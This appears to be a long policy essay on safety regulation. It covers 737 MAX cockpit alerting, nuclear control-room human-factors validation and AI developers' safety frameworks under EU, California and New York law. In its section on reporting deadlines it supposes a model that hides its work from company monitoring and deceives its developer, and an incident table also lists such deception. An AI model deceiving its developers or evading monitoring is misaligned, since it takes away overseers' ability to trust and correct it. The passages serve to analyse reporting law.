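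There are safety reasons for this as well as commercial ones. Pilots who move between two versions of an aircraft may make mistakes if the same fault is displayed differently in each. The FAA's alerting circular advises companies that upgrade existing aircraft to keep the additions compatible with the original approach to alerts. A partial upgrade can be worse than none if it gives the crew two systems with different logic.

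But the same argument can justify exempting every later version, because each resembles the last. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep modifying an old design instead of developing a new one that would have to meet every current rule. The exemption also removes the main advantage of a binding criterion, because passengers and airlines can no longer assume that an aircraft certified this year meets this year's rule.

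### A deadline and its exception

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One provision, now in the U.S. Code under *Pilot training requirements*, requires a manufacturer to show that it designed a new airliner around realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must base those assumptions on test data or other technical validation, and account for what human-factors experts generally accept. The duty is binding but open-ended, and it begins only after the FAA issues related regulations.

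Under another provision, from 27 December 2022 the FAA could not issue a type certificate for an airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew to prioritise their actions. Two versions of the 737, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, were still waiting for certificates. Meeting the requirement would have meant extensive changes to the flight deck and a separate pilot qualification, according to Gate Checked, an aviation blog.

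In a law enacted on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline, Congress exempted any application that a manufacturer had submitted before 27 December 2020. Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* describes the change as a waiver for these two models, which is good evidence that their alerting systems fell short of the new standard.

In return, Congress required the whole MAX family to have a synthetic angle-of-attack system, to deal with false sensor readings, and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed alerts. Boeing may use equivalent changes if the FAA approves them. Under the U.S. Code, Boeing must pay for the changes because it holds the type certificate.

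The timetable started from the certification of the MAX 10. One year after certification, every new MAX must have the improvements before the FAA will issue its airworthiness certificate, the document that clears an individual aircraft to fly. Three years after certification, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Every delay to the MAX 10 therefore also delayed the retrofit of aircraft already in service.

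The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). The resulting deadlines for the two improvements are October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for existing ones, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. At the end of 2026, an airline can still lawfully fly a MAX without the improvements, and the last aircraft may not have them until almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash. These aircraft do have updated MCAS software, which Boeing developed after that accident with more layers of protection. In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA commits to checking the design changes for the other models and monitoring the retrofit of American-registered aircraft.

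Delegation has continued, with more safeguards. The 2020 law includes procedures for reporting interference with a company's delegated staff, including threats, harassment and duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. For the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) announced that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and alerting. The FAA (2025) also restored some of Boeing's authority over individual aircraft, allowing it to issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft from September 2025, in alternating weeks with the FAA.

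### Which part failed

The MAX could be evidence of a bad criterion, of a good criterion that did not apply, or of an unchecked assumption.

The case against the criterion itself is fairly weak, since nothing in the accidents suggests that red is the wrong colour for a warning or that alerting pilots through two senses is excessive. The 2011 rule is arguably incomplete, because it ranks alerts by urgency but does not expressly require a system to identify the failure that caused them all. The NTSB's call for new design standards supports that criticism. The NTSB also pointed to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The Airbus's electronic system displayed failure messages one after another, and French investigators found that the messages did not help the crew diagnose the fault quickly.

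The exemption deserves more of the blame. On both accident flights, a false sensor reading set off the captain's stick shaker, and the 2011 rule requires a way to suppress such false alerts. The FAA's circular treats the sensor as part of the alert function, so the rule would cover false alerts caused by a failed sensor. Congress later made Boeing add almost exactly this feature. Still, nobody has shown that silencing the shaker would have saved either aircraft, and the earlier Lion Air crew landed safely with it running for the entire flight. The NTSB did not recommend changing how older designs are treated, but this is weak evidence for the exemption because the NTSB's report was about safety assessments.

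Of the possible explanations, the unchecked assumption has the strongest evidence. The NTSB identified the assumptions, showed where they entered the analysis, and compared them with three real flights, none of which matched. Delegation was not the main fault, because the FAA's own guidance permitted the assumption and the FAA approved the resulting classification. An official with no ties to Boeing could have followed the same guidance and reached the same classification.

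A fully compliant alerting system would not have exposed the mistake during certification. Boeing's simulator test moved the stabilizer without simulating a sensor failure, so the pilots would have seen no conflicting alerts even on the newest flight deck.

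## What human-factors specialists add: nuclear control rooms

Human-factors engineers check assumptions like Boeing's. They fit equipment, tasks and staffing to what people can reliably do. If a company counts on an operator to answer an alarm, the engineers work out what the operator must notice, decide and do, how much time is available, what else will need attention at that moment, and whether the screen shows the necessary information. Then they watch real crews in a simulator to check their analysis.

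The American control-room rule requires "state-of-the-art human factors principles", so applying it depends heavily on the judgement of human-factors specialists. Specialists at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have explained most of what the rule means in non-binding guides.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted.

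The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause, although it agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were placed where the operators could not see them. The panel displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water but did not directly indicate that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. Alarms had also lost much of their meaning before the accident. A shift supervisor told the commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

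The commission thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation. It suspected that the designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and had neglected slow leaks, in which operators matter a great deal. Poor training and confusing procedures also contributed to the accident. Thirteen months before it, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators in a similar accident had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling, and had urged the company to issue clear instructions, but the company did not. A better panel might not have been enough, although the commissioners all agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have helped significantly.

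The industry already had evidence of the problem from a review published in 1977, which found that control boards at operating plants departed from human-factors principles in many significant ways. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, said these design problems could degrade operators' performance and concluded that designers needed to apply the principles formally.

### What "state-of-the-art" means

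After the accident, the NRC required applicants to submit a control-room design that reflects these principles before committing to build it. The rules also require some specific features, such as a console that displays the plant's main safety readings and an automatic indication that a safety system has been bypassed. An inspector can check those features fairly easily, but the rest of the design is covered only by the general requirement to reflect these principles.

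Reviewers take the meaning of "state-of-the-art principles" from the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), whose current edition dates from 2012. It defines them as the principles that practitioners accept when a company prepares its plan or product. A principle counts as accepted if it appears in a peer-reviewed standard or guidance document, or if scientific research or industrial practice justifies it. This definition is much narrower than the phrase alone, because a company can look up most of what it has to meet. The reference to industrial practice is its weak point, because the reviewers in 1977 were complaining about the industry's practice.

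The NRC keeps the detail in guidance, so it can update that detail without amending the rule. It published NUREG-0711 in 1994 and revised it in 2002, 2004 and 2012, once in response to public comments. By contrast, the FAA's rule on coloured cockpit lights went almost 34 years without an update. An open-ended rule with a separate guide is easier to keep up to date than binding criteria, provided that the regulator keeps paying people to maintain the guide.

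### From the plant's goals to the operator's screen

NUREG-0711 divides a review into 12 elements. The first covers the company's design team, and the last covers how the company will monitor its operators' performance once the plant is running. The analysis works down from what the plant must do to stay safe.

A hypothetical reactor needs a backup pump to cool it when the main pumps fail. The designers first decide who or what should start the pump. They choose an automatic system, with an operator to start the pump by hand if the system fails. They then use task analysis to break the operator's job into steps. The operator must notice that the pump has not started, rule out a faulty reading, find the control, start the pump and confirm that water is flowing. Each step needs an alarm, a display or a control, and any display must be precise enough for its step.

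The specialists next group the tasks into jobs and check the workload of each. An operator who can start a pump in two minutes when little else is happening may have six other things to do when the main pumps fail. If the workload is too heavy, the company can add a person to the shift, move a task to someone else or automate it. The company also uses a risk analysis to find the human actions that matter most to safety, and gives those the most attention.

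The company then does two checks on paper. In one, it compares what operators need with what the control room has. A missing display counts as a discrepancy, and so does a display that no task requires, because clutter makes the useful ones harder to find. In the other, it compares each screen and control with design guidelines. Companies can write their own guidelines, which the NRC reviews, or select from NUREG-0700. The latest edition, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), has 15 sections, on subjects including alarm systems, workstations, automation and failed displays.

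This second check is strict, even though the document has no legal force. A feature is "acceptable" only if every instance of it complies fully with the guideline. But the company does not have to correct every discrepancy. The NRC expects it to fix those that could reduce the margin of safety below an acceptable level. The company can leave less serious ones uncorrected if it justifies this, for example with recent research, but it must consider whether several small faults add up to a large one. Two reviewers should therefore find the same number of discrepancies in a control room, though they may well disagree about which ones matter.

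### Testing the crew in a simulator

A control room can pass both checks and still be unworkable for its crew. The last major test before the plant is built or modified, which the NRC calls integrated system validation, examines how the equipment, software, procedures and crew work together. The company runs the test, and NRC staff review the method and results and may watch.

The company begins by choosing scenarios. The NRC expects a mixture of normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, including every human action that the risk analysis identified and every task that caused trouble at earlier plants. Some scenarios should overload the crew or lead them into a mistake, to test whether they recover. In one example from the guide, a steam generator tube leaks and the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak have also failed. The crew has to diagnose the problem from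 slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The company should not fill the list with textbook accidents or scenarios it expects to go well.

For each scenario, the company specifies what it will measure and which results count as failure. A pass/fail measure might be how long the crew takes to restore cooling. Other measures, such as the crew's workload and understanding of what the plant is doing, help explain a bad result. The pass/fail limits can come from an engineering calculation, the performance of existing plants or expert judgement. A company that submits its test method for approval must include these details, because the NRC will not accept a plan to work them out later.

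The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including displays that the scenario doesn't call for, the background noise and the delay before a reading changes. The participants should resemble the people who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, and the company should not pick its best crews or anyone who took part in earlier evaluations. The company trains the participants until their performance levels off, but not on the scenarios chosen for the trial. The team that runs the trial can work for the same company as the designers, but nobody on it can have worked on the design. The team uses standard instructions and scripted answers, because a tester who hopes for a good result can give a crew hints without meaning to.

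Afterwards, a second person or group checks the analysis. The company also allows a margin of error, because performance may vary more in the real plant than in the trial. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the company has to resolve the problem before the NRC will accept the design. It normally tests the solution with the same method it used to find the problem.

In this guide, the NRC asks for scenarios with failed sensors and for a simulator that gives the crew the same information as the real plant. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS left out the sensor failure, so it would have matched the guide poorly.

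Validation falls between guidance and a design criterion because it requires a result without prescribing the design. Suppose engineers calculate that the crew of the hypothetical reactor has 20 minutes to start the backup pump, and the company sets a pass limit of 16 minutes to leave a margin. Six crews take 7, 8, 8, 10, 11 and 18 minutes. The slowest crew meets the 20-minute deadline but fails the test, and the recording shows that it spent eight minutes searching screens for the pump's control. The company could put the control beside the alarm, rewrite the procedure or install a second automatic starter. The NRC does not need to choose among these fixes, as long as the retest is convincing. A design criterion for the placement of pump controls would also have caught the fault, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

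Six crews is a small sample, however. If one crew in ten would fail, six crews chosen at random would still all pass 53% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten would fail, the company would need 29 crews in a row to succeed, and for one in a hundred it would need 299. The recorded times partly make up for the small sample, since crews that finish in half the time allowed are better evidence than crews that finish with seconds to spare. But simulator trials are still far better for finding bad designs than for proving that a good one will almost never fail.

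The crews also know someone is watching, and they lose nothing by shutting down a simulated reactor. The NRC lists the lack of conflict between production and safety as a possible limitation for the company to record. This limitation is serious, given how reluctant the staff at Milford Haven were to shut down.

Timing is another weakness. In *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation*, Mortenson and Boring say validation currently happens at the end of design, and they propose analyzing human error from the start. By the end, a company has a strong incentive to explain away a failure instead of redesigning the room. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International also recommends considering people as early as possible. NUREG-0711 calls for smaller tests during design, but the formal pass-or-fail decision comes late.

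### The reactor rules of 2026

On 25 March 2026, the NRC approved Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. Companies can use either Part 53 or the older licensing routes, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates. Part 53's section on operators, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, keeps the old phrase almost word for word but extends it from the control room to every location where people's work supports safety.

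The wider scope fits the plants that designers now have in mind. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes proposals to run several reactors from one centre, sometimes far from the site. Operators would do little by hand and mostly supervise automation through screens. They might have almost nothing to do for long stretches, then face a sudden emergency that calls for skills they seldom use. They could also act on the wrong reactor.

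The section mixes wording of very different kinds:

| What the company must provide | Judgement needed to check it |
|---|---|
| State-of-the-art human-factors engineering wherever people support safety | A great deal |
| Enough operators to maintain the plant's safety functions | A great deal |
| A display of trends in important readings, on demand | Some |
| Direct indication of whether certain relief valves are open or closed | Little |
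| A way for licensed operators to start a shutdown immediately from where they are | Little |
| Engineering support from someone with a relevant degree or a professional licence | Almost none, for the qualification itself |

The relief-valve requirement addresses the misleading light at Three Mile Island and shows how a regulator can turn the lesson of an accident into a fairly exact criterion. Elsewhere, Part 53 is looser than the older rules, which call for a safety display console. Part 53 instead describes what operators must be able to see and lets the company choose the equipment.

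The change is greatest for staffing. Under the older rules, a small plant would have needed an exemption to depart from the standard staffing requirements. Part 53 lets a company propose its own staffing numbers. If the plant relies on operators to bring an accident under control, human-factors analyses must support the proposal. If the plant can control an accident without operators, the company must instead show that it will have enough licensed operators to monitor the reactors continuously. The NRC approves the staffing plan together with the licence, so each plant has a specific approved plan even though the rule is open-ended.

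Reviewers also decide how closely to examine a plant, and staff guidance for Part 53 (DRO-ISG-2023-03) directs them to base this on the plant's safety significance, its novelty and its demands on people. Under the outline in NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, they first describe the plant, including how people and automation share the work, and then select what to review. Morrow and Hughes Green expect this to make licensing more efficient and predictable. Both are NRC psychologists who co-wrote the new edition of NUREG-0700, so they are well informed but hardly neutral. The rules are too recent to have produced results.

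Scaling the depth of review makes sense when specialists are scarce, because a simple reactor that shuts itself down safely doesn't need the same review as one that a remote crew must step in to make safe. But scaling relies heavily on a judgement reviewers make before examining the details. Boeing's early classification of MCAS as no worse than a "major" hazard shows what can follow if that judgement is wrong. Reviewing novel features more closely, even where the apparent risk is low, is a sensible protection.

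### HSE's human-factors team

HSE set up a human-factors team for hazardous installations in 1999, five years after Milford Haven. Anderson (2003), one of its specialist inspectors, writes in *Human Factors and COMAH* that the team combined experienced field inspectors with psychologists and ergonomists. Local inspectors usually called the team in because of a concern about a site or after an accident. Its members spent one to five days on site, interviewed everyone from directors to operators, and compared what they were told with what they saw. They then wrote a report for the local inspector and, where necessary, supported improvement notices, prohibition notices and prosecutions.

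What the specialists found suggests why HSE wanted them. Many companies had submitted safety reports that hardly mentioned people. A company would describe the electrical reliability of a critical alarm but leave out the operator who had to respond to it. Other companies cited low rates of ordinary injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

Some companies did put a figure on human error. Anderson gives the example of a claim that an operator would fail to respond to an alarm only once in 10,000 times. A general inspector might accept that figure because it came from a calculation, but a specialist would recognise it as absurdly optimistic for a person under stress. HSE's policy was to make the company state its assumptions and show that the data applied to its own site. In the overflow calculation for the hypothetical chemical plant, replacing one failure in ten with one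 in 10,000 would make the vessel look a thousand times safer, even though nothing about it had changed.

Anderson reported that after three years of the team's work, companies were paying more attention to human factors, and one site had shortened its start-up times after analysing its procedures. This is the team's own assessment. He also wrote that considerable weaknesses remained at many of the most hazardous sites.

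A small team cannot visit every plant, so from the beginning it also trained field inspectors and wrote guidance. HSE has continued this offshore, and its human-factors team is responsible for the 2021 inspection guide. A company does not meet the guide's criteria if it identifies critical tasks only from its existing procedures, because some critical tasks may have no procedure. Other inspectors can apply that test themselves, but under the guide they consult the specialists on harder matters, such as fatigue, safe staffing, a major reorganisation or an incident that may have involved human factors.

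### How much depends on the specialist

An open-ended rule may be only as good as the specialists who apply it. The control room at Three Mile Island is good evidence for this. It displayed both the pressure and the temperature of the cooling water, so a generalist with a list of required readings would have found both present. It took someone who asked what the operators needed to understand, and how quickly, to see that the display was inadequate.

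Regulators do not always have such people. After the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, pressed for a refinery regulator with more technically competent staff. The nuclear industry may face a related problem. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, to the legal minimum, according to K&L Gates. Fewer outsiders will therefore be checking the judgement of the NRC's staff, who have more to judge under Part 53.

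Exact criteria need fewer experts because any inspector can check, at every plant and on every visit, whether a panel shows the position of a relief valve. But somebody has to discover a problem before a regulator can write a criterion for it. The designers of Three Mile Island could have met every exact requirement of their day and still built a control room that failed during a slow leak.

Experts also disagree, and their opinions can be biased. NUREG-0711 warns that people who run a trial may judge a crew's performance more favourably to the design than an objective observer would. A regulator's specialists are under less pressure to approve the design, but they too can see what they expect to see. The guide's precautions, such as stating the limits in advance and comparing different measures of the same thing, would help the regulator's specialists as much as the company.

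These precautions also mean that a regulator needs an expert less often. Setting a 16-minute limit for the crew to start the backup pump takes knowledge of reactors and of people, but once the company and the NRC have agreed on the limit, anyone with a stopwatch can see that a crew that takes 18 minutes has failed. The claim about specialists is therefore roughly right for designing the test but too strong for reading the results. A regulator without specialists could time every crew correctly and still not notice that the company had left out the scenario with the failed radiation monitors.

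## What the law now requires of AI developers' safety frameworks

A nuclear company that wants the NRC to approve its simulator trial must state in advance which results will count as failure. A frontier AI developer sets comparable limits for its own models in its safety framework. The European Union, California and New York have imposed legal duties concerning these frameworks or the risks they cover, but none requires developers to get an official's approval for their limits before using them.

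### What a framework promises

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most of them, the company names a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, and describes the level of capability at which a model would become dangerous. The company tests its models against that threshold and lists the safeguards it will need if a model reaches it. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model, and others protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

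OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development as well.

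Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios.

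Both companies compare the model with what people could do before generative AI, which gives their testers a fixed baseline. But two competent evaluators could read the same test results and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful" or the harm "severe". Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its own framework on the grounds that the science is young and models differ, while xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on scores. These descriptions apply to the versions of the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, and developers revise them often.

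### The duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the most advanced capabilities could seriously harm health, safety, rights or society at scale. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

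Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, contains the main duties. A provider must evaluate its model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These duties have been binding since August 2025, but none of them sets an exact standard.

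Article 55 doesn't mention a safety framework. In the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 114* gives risk-management policies as an example of how a provider might continuously assess and mitigate risk. The provider's duty is therefore to address the risk itself, and writing a document and keeping to it is not enough to meet that duty.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office only since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

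### The code of practice

Providers can consult a voluntary code of practice to learn what "assess and mitigate" involves. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta has declined, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

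The EU code resembles a British Approved Code of Practice, but it gives companies less protection. Its objectives, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that does not adhere to the code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, suggest that such a provider compare its measures with the code's. The provider may also receive more requests for information and access.

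Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory adopts a framework, then identifies and analyses each model's systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It may proceed with the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

The signatory also sets its own criteria for "acceptable" risk. For the main risks, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. It must explain how these tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable and leave an "appropriate" safety margin given the weaknesses of its tests and safeguards.

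Suppose a developer sets its limit for biological weapons at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and its new model scores 55%. The model passes with a safety margin of three points, which lowers the limit to 57%, but fails with a margin of ten points, which lowers it to 50%. The code leaves the size of the margin to judgement, so the result depends on that judgement even though the threshold and the score are exact.

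The code does contain exact requirements. For example, a signatory must:

- finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market
- give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it
- reassess the framework at least every 12 months
- usually update its report on its most capable models at least every six months
- include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

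An official can check all of these with a calendar and the documents. A signatory could meet them all and still release a model with weak safeguards. To object, the official would have to rely on the requirement that safeguards be "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", that is, when people try to defeat them.

The code still has substance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that it went "far beyond current industry practices". Signatories must also give the AI Office a detailed justification for releasing each model, so officials at least have something specific to question if the justification is bad.

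### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies much more on the developer's own words. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

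The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the risks of using its models internally, but the law doesn't prescribe the approach. One of the ten is the use of outside assessors, but a company doesn't have to hire any, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out.

Once a company publishes its framework, the promises in it become binding. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks them. The same penalty applies if the company fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. The company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

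The legislature took more care to be exact about which developers the law covers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These considerations are close to Diver's tests of clarity and ease of use. The department must also keep the definitions aimed at models that are actually at the frontier, which is his test of fit.

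New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, S. 6953-B, would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

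The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, no longer bans unreasonable risk. It closely follows California's law and covers the same ten matters, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Hochul's criticism of the earlier wording had merit, because "unreasonable risk" would have left companies and courts to work out how much risk was too much. However, "in detail" is also imprecise. The amendment made compliance easier mainly by removing the question of how safe a model has to be.

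New York has one advantage over California in that a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and may add reporting and publication requirements. The office could therefore specify what counts as enough detail without new legislation. Developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

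| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes | No, but providers outside it must show another adequate way to comply | Yes | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| Is it exact? | No | On dates and documents, but hardly on how safe a model must be | On dates and documents, but not on the substance of a framework | The same as California |
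| Who decides the content? | The provider first, then the Commission | The provider, following the code's steps | The developer, under ten headings | The developer, under ten headings, with possible extra rules from a state office |
| What can the enforcer punish? | Failure to evaluate, mitigate, report or secure | Only a breach of the Act itself | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and broken promises, at up to $1 million each | The same failures, at up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one |

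The differences matter most when a framework is vague. A developer might promise to have "appropriate safeguards" in place before it releases a model able to help novices make a biological weapon, then add a filter that outside testers defeat in an afternoon. California's Attorney General would have to prove that the filter was not "appropriate" as the developer used the word, or that the developer had misled the public about it. The Commission could argue that the developer had failed to mitigate the risk, regardless of the framework's wording. If the framework had instead promised a filter that withstands 40 hours of expert attack, the Attorney General could easily prove a violation. In California, a developer can therefore make itself harder to punish by writing a vaguer framework.

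### Fixed deadlines, loose triggers

The most exact criteria in these laws are the deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in New York. In both states it has 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code's deadlines depend on the harm:

| Event | California | New York | EU code |
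|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report required | No report required | 5 days |
| Someone steals a model's weights and a death results | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for the breach, 10 for the death |
| A model causes serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic or loss of control injures someone | 72 hours, on the same condition | 2 days |
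| A model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days | 72 hours | No deadline unless serious harm or a security breach results |

The American states look stricter than the EU for some events and much more lenient for others. Under both state laws, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and by then a warning about the theft is far less useful. The EU's deadlines, however, come from a voluntary code, and Article 55 requires only that a provider report "without undue delay".

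A deadline is also only as exact as the event that starts it. Suppose engineers notice on 1 March that a model has hidden some of its work from the company's monitoring. By 4 March they have enough evidence to reasonably believe that it was deceiving them in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, and a formal review confirms this on 15 March. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough for a reasonable belief, so the report is due on 7 March. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, so the report is due on 19 March if that happened on 4 March, or on 30 March if it happened when the review ended.

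New York's wording is better because it removes most of what a developer could gain from a slow review, but someone still has to decide when a belief became reasonable. In either state, a developer that concludes the deception did not materially increase the risk has nothing to report. The 30-second limit for fire alarms is easier to apply because the time starts when a detector activates. Under these state laws, the company that has to report also makes the first judgement about whether there is an incident.

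### A promise that the company can rewrite

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold until a particular safeguard is in place. A rival releases a similar model while the safeguard is still months away. The developer can wait, amend its framework, or release the model anyway and risk a fine. In California, the fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation, even for the smallest company the duty covers.

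Amending the framework is the easiest of these for a company that wants to move quickly. SB 53 and New York's law both allow a developer to make a material change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law requires the new version to be as protective as the old one, or sets a standard for the justification beyond the ban on misleading statements. The text also leaves room for argument about which version binds the company between the change and its publication.

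Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a framework can change. The version in METR's 2025 comparison included conditions for halting both release and development. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would continue and determine the pace of development.

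This is a serious argument, and a pause by one company might well achieve little. But it also shows the limits of any law that only enforces a company's own promises. A developer worried about its rivals will promise only what it thinks it can do without falling behind. A common minimum would reduce that worry, because every developer the law covered would have to meet it.

SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it publishes to comply with the statute, but it doesn't require that framework to include every voluntary pledge the developer has made elsewhere. The web page revision therefore doesn't show that a company can avoid its legal obligations by editing the page. However, a developer could also remove a similar pledge from its statutory framework, as long as it explained the change.

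Holding a developer to its own safety framework still has some value. If a promise becomes expensive, the developer has to keep it anyway, break it and risk a penalty, or withdraw it publicly, where customers, journalists and its own staff can object. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the authorities. These pressures make a developer more honest about how much protection it provides, but they don't determine how much it must provide.

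OSHA's inspectors can also cite a refinery for breaking its own stricter limits, but those limits must at least meet good engineering practice. California and New York set no equivalent minimum for AI developers' frameworks. The EU comes closer, because the code requires a signatory to keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art" and to record how and why it made each change. A signatory that weakened its framework could therefore breach the code, and it would still have a duty to mitigate risk under Article 55.

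### Pressure from Washington

Federal law could override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework to replace them. According to CSIS, the administration then became more worried about dangerous models after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Officials considered requiring a review before release, but the June 2026 order only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

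On 12 June the government also issued an export-control directive that blocked access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. Export controls can stop a release quickly, but they don't specify in advance which safeguards would be enough.

Later that summer, the Senate Commerce Committee was preparing to consider frontier AI legislation, and the three leading developers had each published a blueprint for a federal law, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI, an advocacy group that wants government to set compulsory standards, argues that Congress should not replace state laws with anything weaker. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal law that doesn't require developers to follow a framework could leave California's Attorney General with nothing to enforce.

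### Does any law require adequate safety?

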